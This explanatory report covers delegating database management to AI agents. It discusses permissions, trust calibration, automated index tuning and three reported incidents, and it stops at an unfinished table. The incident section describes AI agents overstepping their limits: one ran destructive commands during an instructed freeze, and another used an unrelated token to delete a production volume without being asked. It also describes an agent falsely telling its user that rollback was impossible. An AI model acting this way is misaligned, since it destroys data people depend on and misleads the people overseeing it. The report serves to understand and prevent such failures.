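# Delegating database management and operational decisions to AI: risks and safeguards

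## Terms for databases, agents and trust

A database is an organised store of records, such as customer accounts, orders and payments, which programs read and change by sending it commands. Somebody has to tune it for speed, change its structure when the software around it changes, find out why it has stopped responding, and remove what is no longer needed. Organisations have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software and reading the results. An agent works quickly and at any hour, but its wrong commands also take effect quickly, and some of them can't be undone.

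In an invented example, a developer at a company that sells garden furniture spends the afternoon on a customer's complaint, then asks her coding agent to clear out the test data so that the team can start fresh in the morning. The agent starts in a folder on her laptop, where a file gives the address of a database called shop_staging. But her command window still holds a setting from the afternoon's work that points to a database called shop, and the agent connects through that setting. It finds 300 orders with email addresses ending in example.com and 40,000 others. The agent now has to work out whether this is the database she meant.

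An agent's starting information may not identify the database. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends to its model at the start of a session. This includes a short description of the environment, which names the current folder and the type of command shell but has no entry for the database. Unless the developer supplies that information, the model has to infer it from file names, settings and the database's contents.

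### What a database holds and how it changes

Production is the live system that customers depend on, and staging is the copy that engineers use for testing. Engineers make staging resemble production so that test results apply to both, giving it the same tables and often much of the same data. Production may well contain test orders too, because engineers place them to check that a live shop works. A database's contents are therefore poor evidence of whether it is production or staging, and its address and the account used to reach it are better.

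A database table holds records of one kind. In an orders table, for example, each row is one order, and each column holds one fact about it, such as the date or the price. A row change adds, alters or deletes records. A schema change alters the database's structure, such as by adding a column or dropping (deleting) a table. Schema changes also affect programs, because one that expects a column will fail once the column is removed, even if nobody needs the data it held.

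PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has different access rules for the two kinds of change. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, the account that creates a table normally owns it, and at first only the owner or a superuser (an account with unlimited rights) can do anything with it. The owner can then grant other accounts the right to read, add, update or delete rows. According to the PostgreSQL reference text hosted by begriffs open source, the owner cannot separately grant the right to drop the table or alter its definition, though making another account a member of the owning role has a similar effect. An agent that connects under an ordinary account therefore cannot drop the orders table. If the account can delete rows, the agent can still empty the table, which would be nearly as bad for the furniture company.

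A transaction groups statements so that they all take effect when someone commits them, or none do if someone rolls them back. In the invented case, the agent could open a transaction, run the deletion and read the count of deleted rows that the database returns. A count of 40,300 would mean that the condition was wrong and had matched every order, and a rollback would restore them all. The expected count of 300 would not rule out a connection to the wrong database if both databases contain 300 such orders. Rollback is no longer possible after the commit. Many database clients commit each statement separately unless the user opens a transaction first, and some databases, including MySQL, commit immediately when a statement drops a table.

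A backup is a copy of data that an organisation keeps so that it can restore the data after a loss, ideally stored where an accident that destroys the original cannot reach it. A snapshot is a copy of stored data as it stood at one moment. Storage systems can often take a snapshot in seconds, but may keep it beside the original under the same account, where the same credentials can delete both. Neither a backup nor a snapshot includes changes made after it was taken. Restoring a backup from two in the morning therefore loses the day's orders, unless the organisation also keeps a log of later changes and can replay it up to a chosen moment, which engineers call point-in-time recovery.

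### How an agent runs a command

A language model takes in text and produces text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains to developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. Other software does that, in a loop:

1. The software sends the model the user's request together with a list of tools, one of which might run database queries.
2. The model returns a structured request that names a tool and gives the query it proposes.
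3. The software runs the query, using an account and password that somebody configured beforehand.
4. The software adds the output, perhaps a count of rows or an error, to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns an ordinary message without a tool request.

The database checks which account sent a command and takes no part in the model's reasoning. If the agent uses the developer's own account, the database receives the same text under the same account name whether the model proposed a deletion or the developer typed it, and will run it in either case.

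An agent's closing message deserves some suspicion. Bolin gives the example of a message saying that the agent has added the file the user asked for, and notes that such a message ends the turn, although the agent's main output is often the changes it made on the machine. The model generates this message the same way it generates everything else, so if it reports "I removed the test data", someone still has to check the database to find out whether that is true.

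### Instructions and permissions

If the developer had added "never touch production" to her request, the sentence would have become part of the text that the model processes. That would probably make an accident less likely, but it could not rule one out. If the model mistakes shop for the staging database, it can delete the orders despite the instruction. The warning may also be shortened during a long session. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a turn, and once the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, as Bolin explains. A warning from the start of the session may then reach the model only in condensed form.

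An instruction works as a request to the model, whereas a permission is a limit that other software enforces regardless of what the model concludes. An agent may still mistake the production database for another one, but if its account has no right to delete rows in production, the database rejects the deletion with an error and the data remains intact.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. Text in the prompt or in the agent's file of standing instructions shapes what the model tries to do, but doesn't change what the surrounding program allows. That program applies three kinds of rule: an allow rule lets an action run without asking the user, an ask rule makes it wait for the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks it. The program checks deny rules first, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

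How reliable a limit is also depends on where it is enforced. Claude Code's rules for shell commands compare the text of a command with a pattern, and Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around a program. For example, a rule that blocks commands beginning "git push" (which sends code to a shared repository) allows the same operation if an extra option appears between the two words. A database privilege doesn't have this gap, because the database checks the operation itself, however the command is written. Limits can also cover less than a user expects. The sandbox in Codex, a set of restrictions on files and network access, applies to the agent's built-in shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own limits. These may include a database tool that someone has added.

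Slides for a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask. The operating system should enforce the limits on what the agent can touch, so that they hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly distinguishes agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has, from autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it work without a user. A calculator program that runs all day unsupervised has little agency and much autonomy. An agent that has full rights over a production database but asks before every step has much agency and little autonomy, and its safety depends entirely on the quality of the answers it gets.

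### Trust, reliance and calibration

Algorithmic trust means relying on an automated output without independently checking it at the time of use. Examples include a developer who accepts an agent's report that the test data is gone without checking the database, and an engineer who pastes an agent's suggested setting into production without testing it.

This definition concerns conduct. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, reserves the word "trust" for an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It uses "reliance" for the conduct. Either can occur without the other. For example, an engineer who doubts a repair script may run it anyway because she has no time to read it. Conduct is more useful to define for anyone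 who must later judge a delegation, since records can show whether somebody checked an output but will rarely show how confident that person felt.

Trust in a system should match what it can do, which Lee and See call calibrated trust. For a database agent, that means relying on it as much as its measured reliability on the task warrants. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust and can lead to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call misuse, in which people rely on automation too much and stop monitoring it properly or make biased decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, is a form of misuse. Trust that falls short of capability can lead to disuse, in which people neglect automation that would have helped them. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted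 off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose a filter inspects 10,000 database commands, 10 of them dangerous. It catches 99% of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 10 correct warnings and 100 false ones, so about one warning in eleven is correct. Engineers who learn this from experience will start to ignore the warnings, even though the filter is accurate by most standards.

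Trust also has to be calibrated separately for each function, which Lee and See call functional specificity. In an invented test, an agent might give sound advice on 99 of 100 slow queries but clear test data correctly in only 85 of 100 attempts. A team that gives both kinds of output the same quick glance has not judged the two tasks separately. If it delegates 200 clean-ups a year at that rate, it should expect about 30 to go wrong. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, meaning that trust follows changes in capability over time. If a supplier replaces the model behind an agent, the team has a reason to measure its performance again.

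Measurement matters more with these systems than it did with an autopilot. People can base their trust in automation on its past performance, on an understanding of how it works, or on the purpose its designers built it for. Lee and See report that trust based on only one of these can be fragile. Few users of a language model can usefully inspect how it works, so they rely mostly on its past performance, and performance in staging may not carry over to production.

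None of this justifies general suspicion of automation, and wariness may not make people better at monitoring it. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%, though one study is thin support. Failures can also begin with designers and managers. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for automation that is introduced without regard to its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. A company makes this mistake if it hands all its database changes to an agent and tells one engineer to "keep an eye on it", however carefully she reads them.

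### Four levels of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees, and what separates them is the moment at which a person sees the action.

| Level | When a person sees the action | The furniture company's test data |
|---|---|---|
| The system advises | Before it happens; the person carries it out | The agent writes the deletion, and the developer checks the connection and runs it |
| It acts after approval | Before it happens; the software waits for an answer | The agent proposes the deletion, and it runs once she accepts |
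| It acts and reports | Afterwards | The agent deletes the rows, and she reads what it deleted |
| It acts unobserved | Never, unless something goes wrong | A job clears test data every night, and nobody reads its log |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote undersea operations. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers one for data work, from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where they are unnecessary. At level 1, a model suggests new settings, and a person must validate and apply them. At level 2, the agent has direct access to the database and adjusts it in a loop, within a workflow that people designed. At level 3, the agent designs the workflow under supervision. The scale mainly tracks who plans the work. It does not specify whether a level 2 agent waits for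 consent before each adjustment, which matters more to someone worried about losing data.

Feng and colleagues' scale is closer, since it is based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, but has no other control. The four levels here split the observer role in two, because logs offer much more protection when someone reads them each morning than when nobody opens them. Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so even a highly capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action.

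Levels are set for each task, so one agent can work at several. The furniture company might let its agent read staging tables and report afterwards, require approval before it deletes anything there, and accept only advice on production.

The label has to match what the software does. If the only safeguard is a prompt telling the agent to ask before doing anything consequential, the model decides what counts as consequential, and Feng and colleagues note that judging this reliably may be hard. Any action the model fails to recognise as consequential runs at the level of acting and reporting, or lower. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic, an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user. This may well stop some bad commands, but no person has approved the ones that pass.

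Levels can also shift without anyone deciding that they should. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that for shell commands, the program normally saves that answer as a rule for all future sessions in the same code repository. A developer who is tired of prompts can therefore exempt a whole group of related commands from approval.

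## Which tasks organisations have handed over

Database administrators, the people who keep an organisation's databases running, have more signals to watch than they can easily follow. *DBAIOps* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) describes an alert about slow log writes for which an experienced administrator had to pick 61 relevant measurements out of 445. *DBAgent* (Chen, Chen and colleagues) analysed requests to the administrators of Huawei's cloud data warehouse, a hosted database for large-scale analysis. Overloaded systems made up 31% of the requests, slow queries 23% and customers' questions 21%. Tuning a slow query took an average of 8.4 rounds of investigation, 6.2 tools and comparisons of 27 measurements.

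People tend to put off work that sets off no alarm, and they rarely go back to the indexes they have created. An index is a separate structure that lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. It takes up space, and the database has to update it whenever the rows change, so useless indexes slow down writing. *Automatic Indexing in Oracle*, by Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, reports a test in which a typical workload from the business software NetSuite used only about a fifth of some 3,600 indexes that people had created over the years. The unused ones filled 60% of the index space, though some of them may still serve a report that runs once a year.

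Speed is another reason to delegate. Zhou and colleagues say critical services are allowed less than 52.6 minutes of downtime a year. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and start reading, two night-time failures use up most of that time. Vendors also say that administrators are scarce. pgEdge (2026), which sells PostgreSQL software, describes them as hard to hire and expensive to keep, but its announcement gives no figures for the shortage.

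These reasons apply to nearly every database task, so the choice of which ones to hand over depends more on how soon someone can tell that a change was wrong, and on whether undoing it restores what was there before.

### Index tuning in Azure SQL Database

Azure SQL Database is Microsoft's hosted version of its SQL Server database. Its automatic tuning reads performance data about the queries that a customer's programs run. It can create an index, drop an index, or make a query return to an earlier execution plan, which is the sequence of steps the database follows to answer it. None of these changes alters a customer's records. According to Microsoft, an index goes through these steps:

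1. The service identifies an index that might speed up the workload. It skips tables larger than 10 GB, and it makes no recommendation if the index would fill the database beyond 90% of its maximum size.
2. It waits for a period of low load and builds the index on the live database. Once it has started, it doesn't pause or cancel, even if the load unexpectedly rises.
3. It compares the performance of the queries with their performance before the change. This takes between 30 minutes and 72 hours, and longer for queries that run less often.
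4. It keeps the index if performance has clearly improved, and otherwise removes it. If it detects a slowdown during the comparison, it removes the index immediately.

The service reports its actions on a recommendation through status labels such as "Validating" and "Reverted", which the customer can follow. Microsoft keeps this history for 21 days, so somebody has to read it within that time or have it sent elsewhere for longer storage.

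Microsoft also supplies each recommendation as a script, but if an administrator runs the script herself, the service neither measures the result nor reverts it. She loses the check that catches bad recommendations, even though she may feel safer for having read the command. She would have to measure performance before and after the change and remove the index herself if performance got worse.

By default, Microsoft turns on only execution plan correction, and customers have to turn on index creation and index dropping. The exception is the database in its Fabric analytics platform, where index creation is also on from the start. Plan correction is the least intrusive of the three because it returns a query to a plan that has already worked. Without it, Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* explains, users must periodically look for queries that have slowed down, find a previous good plan for each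 and force the database to use it. Microsoft identifies slower queries with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for different amounts of variation around them. The service repeats the test as more executions come in, so a few slow runs are less likely to trigger a correction.

Dropping an index is riskier, because the service must infer from past use that nobody will need it. It treats an index as unused after 90 days without use, and it never drops one that enforces a rule such as "no two customers may have the same number". An index used only for the annual accounts would look unused for most of the year. If the service dropped it, the accounts would run slowly until somebody rebuilt the index, but no data would be lost.

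### How often the tuning is wrong

*Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Microsoft, reports that the company's automatic indexing service recommended indexes for every database in Azure SQL Database, applied them automatically for a large fraction, and significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands. *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2019 paper for the finding that the service had to revert around 11% of the indexes it created because queries became slower. If a team ran 50 recommendations as scripts and the same rate applied, it would be left with five or six indexes that the service would have removed.

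The errors begin when a tuning program, before building an index, uses the database's query optimiser to estimate how much work a query would take if the index existed. The optimiser, which is the component that chooses execution plans, may underestimate how many rows a step will produce and so choose a method that looks up matches one row at a time. This method is quick for ten rows and very slow for ten million. Wu and colleagues traced most of the significant slowdowns they studied to it.

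They also showed that an overall improvement can hide queries that got worse. They tuned 724 queries from benchmark and real databases, one query at a time. Total running time fell by 47%, from 5.44 hours to 2.88, but 46 of the queries became slower. A shop whose checkout page depends on one of those 46 could be worse off despite the overall improvement. In another experiment, which added indexes one by one, the total running time for one real database rose from 8.73 hours to 13.32.

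Azure's revert catches many such cases, but Azure may not report the cause. Virtual-DBA, a database services firm, describes an index that Azure created and then removed. The index slowed frequent bulk loading of new rows, raising resource use by 108.15% for the affected queries but only 3.89% for the database overall. Azure's reports didn't identify the query responsible, so the firm had to find it in a separate record of query performance.

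The status labels could also mislead, at least in 2019. In a test for Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Performance Tuning* (2019), one index had the status "Executing" for hours, although it didn't exist and no command to create it was running. The index appeared about half an hour after the tester stopped the artificial load, but his trace of index creations didn't record it. Microsoft may have changed both behaviours since then. Even so, a tuning service's reports are worth checking against the database itself before anyone relies on them.

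### How Oracle tests an index before queries use it

Oracle Autonomous Database is a hosted service in which Oracle takes over much of the administration. According to Oracle's *Manage Automatic Indexing on Autonomous Database*, customers turn on automatic indexing with a single command. The feature then creates and maintains indexes without further instruction and reports what it has done.

The system that Chakkappen and colleagues describe follows a different order from Azure's. A background task starts at intervals, for example every 15 minutes, and lists candidate indexes from the columns that queries search on. These candidates are only descriptions at this stage, so they take up no space and queries cannot use them. The task checks whether the optimiser would choose each index and, if so, builds it, keeps it hidden from the customer's queries, and reruns past statements with it. The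 task makes the index visible only if a statement improves by more than a set threshold and the benefit over a day outweighs the work of keeping the index up to date.

Azure lets live queries use a new index while it measures their performance, and it removes the whole index if performance falls. Oracle first tests the index while hiding it from live queries. If one statement becomes slower, Oracle keeps that statement on its earlier plan and lets the others use the index. Oracle's method exposes customers to fewer bad plans, but the test uses resources on the production system, and Oracle limits how much it may use. According to Chakkappen and colleagues, Oracle does not test on a copy because the copy would need the same data as production, which is expensive, and because the full workload would be hard to replay there, particularly the statements that change rows.

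The reported results come from Oracle's own tests. In the NetSuite workload, the task created 259 candidate indexes and made 59 visible, and performance improved by 15%, a good result for an application that people had already tuned for years. On Swingbench, a standard benchmark, throughput rose from about 46 transactions a second to 689, but the testers had first removed all the performance indexes to imitate a neglected database. In a data warehouse that loaded a lot of new data, the task listed 180 candidates and built none, because maintaining them would have taken more resources than they saved. Some customers run the feature in production, but Oracle keeps their names and results confidential.

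### When measurement and a revert are enough

Index tuning is unusually safe to delegate. The database already records the number that tuning is meant to improve, and the result is normally known within three days. An index holds only information derived from the table, so removing it deletes nothing the company needs. However, a three-day comparison can miss the effect on a job that runs at the end of the month.

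Memory settings are a harder case. PostgreSQL's work_mem setting limits how much memory an operation may use before it writes temporary data to disk. Chen and colleagues point out that raising the limit can reduce these writes but may leave the server short of memory when many queries run at once. A higher limit could therefore pass a test when the server is quiet and still cause it to run out of memory when it is busy. Researchers have built programs that search for good settings for a given workload and a fixed goal, such as a shorter response time. Teams that use them need measurements from busy periods and a way to restore the old values quickly.

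Diagnosis has no such number to optimise. Chen and colleagues reproduce a repair record in which response times jumped from about 300 milliseconds to more than 15 seconds. The engineers ruled out a shortage of processing power and found a transaction that had been open for more than 40 minutes, but they recorded the root cause as a missing index. Someone who only ended the transaction might have seen response times recover and closed the case, and the problem could have returned the next day. An automatic revert would not have helped in that case, because response times would have improved.

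### Diagnosis by language models

Huawei has added an agent called DBAgent to the monitoring service of its cloud data warehouse. It reads system measurements, logs, settings and execution plans, and searches manuals and past repair records. When a query is slow, the agent may check the disk, find an unusual number of temporary files, examine the execution plan for the cause, and search the manuals for a remedy. Chen and colleagues trained the agent on frozen copies of past incidents, so a program could compare its answers with the causes and remedies that experts had recorded. A new incident has no recorded answer, so someone has to judge the agent's report on its evidence.

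Huawei deployed DBAgent as an adviser, although the paper calls it autonomous. Its tools are read-only and limited to an approved list. If it recommends changing a setting, altering the database's structure or ending a user's session, the request goes to a person for approval through the company's existing procedure. Before administrators see a report, a second language model checks whether the evidence supports each claim and flags doubtful cases for human attention.

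From February to June 2025, the agent served more than 1,000 employees in Huawei's internal business system, and people had to handle 60% fewer support questions than the historical average. From July to September 2025, a large Chinese bank used it on more than 15 database clusters, and the average time to handle a problem fell by 87%.

These are the developers' own figures, and comparisons with an earlier period can't separate the agent's effect from other changes. A shorter handling time doesn't show that the diagnoses were right, since accepting every report without reading it would also save time. Chen and colleagues attribute 19% of the failures to outdated documentation, 17% to rare faults and 9% to fabrication by the model. This suggests that an organisation can prevent some errors by keeping its manuals up to date, which is probably cheaper than buying a better model. The breakdown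 covers only the failures, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses succeeded.

DBAIOps covers more products, 25 database systems by its developers' count. It stores maintenance experience in a graph that links symptoms, measurements and causes. When an alert arrives, it follows the links to related measurements, including ones that look normal. A language model then uses the findings to write a report with probable causes and suggested repairs. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model needs this guidance. Given the alert about slow log writes, the model DeepSeek-R1 listed many possible causes without settling on one, while a conventional tool identified a measurement as the cause only because it had crossed a preset limit.

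The system runs on separate machines and collects its measurements through queries that, according to Zhou and colleagues, put negligible load on the database. They report 20 deployments in fields including finance, energy and healthcare. This count is a vendor's claim, because several of the paper's contributors work for the company that sells the product.

pgEdge's AI DBA Workbench, which the company launched in April 2026, leaves execution to the administrator. It monitors PostgreSQL databases and includes an assistant that can inspect a database's structure, look up past measurements and test slow queries. The assistant supplies the commands for a repair, and the administrator decides whether to run them. The launch announcement contains no results from customers.

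One of the assistant's tools is EXPLAIN ANALYZE, a PostgreSQL command that executes a statement and reports how it ran and how long each step took. Using it on a query that only reads data is harmless apart from the load, but using it on a deletion deletes the rows. An organisation that wants an agent only to diagnose problems should therefore check that the agent's account can't change data.

### Answering business questions

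Some agents translate a question in ordinary language into a database query, run it and report the answer. They read the names of tables and columns and the rows the query returns. They need only read access, so they can't delete data, but they can still expose personal data or slow down production with a heavy query.

The agent can give a wrong answer. In an invented example, a manager at the furniture company asks for September's revenue. The agent adds up 1,200 orders and replies £180,000, but customers had cancelled 100 of them, worth £15,000. The query ran without an error, and the database cannot check what the manager meant by revenue. If she orders stock based on that figure, there is no database change to revert.

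The agent chooses how to calculate revenue and then reports to the manager, who sees only the result and probably can't read the query. The agent therefore does more than advise her, even though she makes the decision. The company could reduce this risk by having an analyst define revenue once and requiring the agent to use that definition. A team can separately test the accuracy of the queries before relying on them.

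### Schema changes and infrastructure code

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code read and edit the files in a code repository. To change a database's schema, an agent writes a migration, a script that alters the database's structure when somebody runs it. Agents can also edit infrastructure code, the files that describe the servers and databases a company wants. A separate program reads these files and creates, alters or deletes servers and databases to match, so removing a few lines that describe a database may cause the program to delete it.

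The agent's authority depends on who runs the scripts it writes. If it can only edit files, and a colleague reviews them before anything reaches production, it acts as an adviser. If it also has a password for the live system, it can run the migration before anyone has read the script.

Tests can show whether the company's programs still work after a migration, but only in the cases somebody thought to test. Undoing a migration may also fail to restore the data. If a migration drops the column that holds delivery instructions, a second migration can add the column again, but it will be empty until somebody restores the contents from a backup.

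Automated tuning can also remove a warning that would have helped here. In Azure SQL Database, an ordinary index on a column blocks dropping that column. If the service created the index automatically, the command removes both the column and the index, according to Microsoft's *Database Advisor performance recommendations for Azure SQL Database*. This spares developers from errors about indexes they never made. But the service created the index because queries were searching on that column, so an error might have prompted somebody to ask why the agent wanted to drop the column.

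### Responding to outages

Cloud providers run databases for many customers, so they have reason to automate their response to failures. Huawei's service starts DBAgent when a fault alert arrives, so the investigation can begin before an engineer is available. Any repair that changes the system still requires a person.

Oracle describes a different division of work for Autonomous Database. It claims to monitor each database with more than 8,000 measurements and 1,500 alarms (Oracle, 2025). Every deviation automatically opens a service request, which Oracle's operations staff investigate and resolve without any action by the customer. The customer has handed over the whole job, mostly to Oracle's staff, while software does the monitoring.

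An agent that also carries out repairs needs tighter limits, because common emergency actions vary in how much harm they can do. Adding a server is usually easy to reverse. Restarting a database interrupts its work and forces uncommitted transactions to start again. Switching to a standby copy that lags a minute behind production may lose the last minute's orders. A company that buys an incident-response agent should therefore find out which of these actions the agent can take without approval, and whether each has its own setting. If one setting covers them all, allowing the agent to add a server also allows it to switch to the standby.

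## How production data was lost in recorded incidents

Between July 2025 and April 2026, three founders published accounts reporting that an AI agent had deleted records in systems their customers or members relied on. When Azure or Oracle removes an index by mistake, by comparison, queries slow down but the records survive. In two of the three cases, the company running the platform replied publicly. The founders and these companies have an interest in who is blamed, so their accounts need to be read with some care. But they know which command ran and what it returned, and press summaries got several of those details wrong.

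### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit is a service where people build software by describing it to an AI agent, and it also hosts the finished program and its database. Jason Lemkin used it to build a web application around a database of business contacts. His company, SaaStr, runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code, meaning that it should change nothing until further notice. By SaaStr's count, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

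During the freeze, the agent ran some queries that returned no rows, then ran destructive commands against the live database, deleting 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's account doesn't reproduce the commands, and its explanation that the agent "panicked" doesn't clarify why it ran them. According to SaaStr, the commands reached live data because Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production, a setup that heise online's *Artificial intelligence* also reported. SaaStr admits that it had never considered this possibility.

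The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so eleven warnings did not change the agent's access to the database.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. On 18 July he wrote on X, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. Replit's description of the feature, quoted by The Stack, expressly included database changes, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

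Reports differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) says Lemkin did so manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work because of the incident, but SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he had spent building before the deletion, so these may be the same hours.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and NDTV reports that he promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began giving each application separate development and production databases. It also announced a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

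### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Terraform is a widely used program for applying infrastructure code. It lists everything it manages in a state file. If that file is missing, Terraform runs as if nothing exists yet.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering through an online course platform. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes what happened on the evening of 26 February:

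1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had the agent add the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the two apart.
2. At about ten o'clock, the agent ran Terraform on his new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform started to build everything again.
3. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete only those.
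4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the clean-up as it had begun and would run "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything in the state file. It argued that Terraform had created the duplicates, so removing them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead.

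The command deleted the course platform's network, servers and database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Deleting the database also deleted AWS's automated snapshots of it. Grigorev's timeline mentions "auto-approve", an option that makes Terraform skip its confirmation prompt.

Terraform deleted the production system because the old state file accurately listed it. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates. Anyone checking the command beforehand would have had to ask which system the file described.

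Grigorev could see a record of a backup made at two that morning, but he couldn't open it. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill, and support staff answered within 40 minutes. They confirmed that the deletion request covered the database and all its snapshots, but they found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev says this brought everything back, but he doesn't say when AWS took the snapshot, and it would lack any submissions made after that.

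### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, used the code editor Cursor, whose built-in agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The hosting company Railway stored the PocketOS database on a volume, its term for a unit of storage attached to a program.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential that did not match. It searched for another and found an access token (a long password that programs use) in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, which held the production database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

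The agent, when asked for an explanation, replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation of its own error is weak evidence of the cause, but this explanation is consistent with the other facts.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. He claims that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation or environment, so every token had full rights. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports Railway's reply that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project and one environment, but that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process made it hard to see which kind to choose.

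Both men have a point. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent out of production. But Abdelwahab doesn't describe a stored token that can only change domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token restricted to production could presumably have deleted the same volume.

Railway delayed deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours but carried out deletions requested by programs immediately. After this incident, it added the same delay to program requests, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026).

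PocketOS also lost access to its recent backups. Railway's *Backups* describes daily, weekly and monthly copies of a volume. Crane quotes a warning from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that the backups were stored in the same place as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable. Crane couldn't restore them, and his most recent usable copy was three months old. When renters arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

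### What is settled about PocketOS

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane posted on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, gives the same date. Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), implies that it happened on Saturday and wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.

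PocketOS's agent was working on a task in staging when it ran a command that affected production. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that PocketOS was using the agent against live infrastructure, which describes the agent's access more accurately than its assigned task.

The often repeated figure of a 30-hour outage probably comes from a misreading. It appears in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry whose summary is labeled "AI generated". Crane's 30 hours were the time between the deletion and when he wrote about it. By then his customers were working again, with three months of data missing.

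Railway later recovered the production data. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so early stories based on it describe a three-month gap. On Sunday he announced that the data was back, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that restoring it had taken 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers have set up their own.

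The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained even after the recovery. It measures that gap from the old backup that Crane had used as a stopgap, so it probably repeated his first description. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data", while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) more cautiously says "apparently in full". Crane confirms the recovery, but his quoted statements don't give a record count that would show whether it was complete.

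The disaster backups existed all weekend, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It took most of the two days to find out that a copy existed and to reach someone who could restore it.

### Four links in a chain

In all three cases, somebody held a belief without checking it, and the agent had more authority than the task needed. The cases also suggest two later steps in a common sequence, though both need some correction: the agent runs a command that nobody can undo, and no copy of the data is beyond that command's reach.

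| Link | Replit and SaaStr | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
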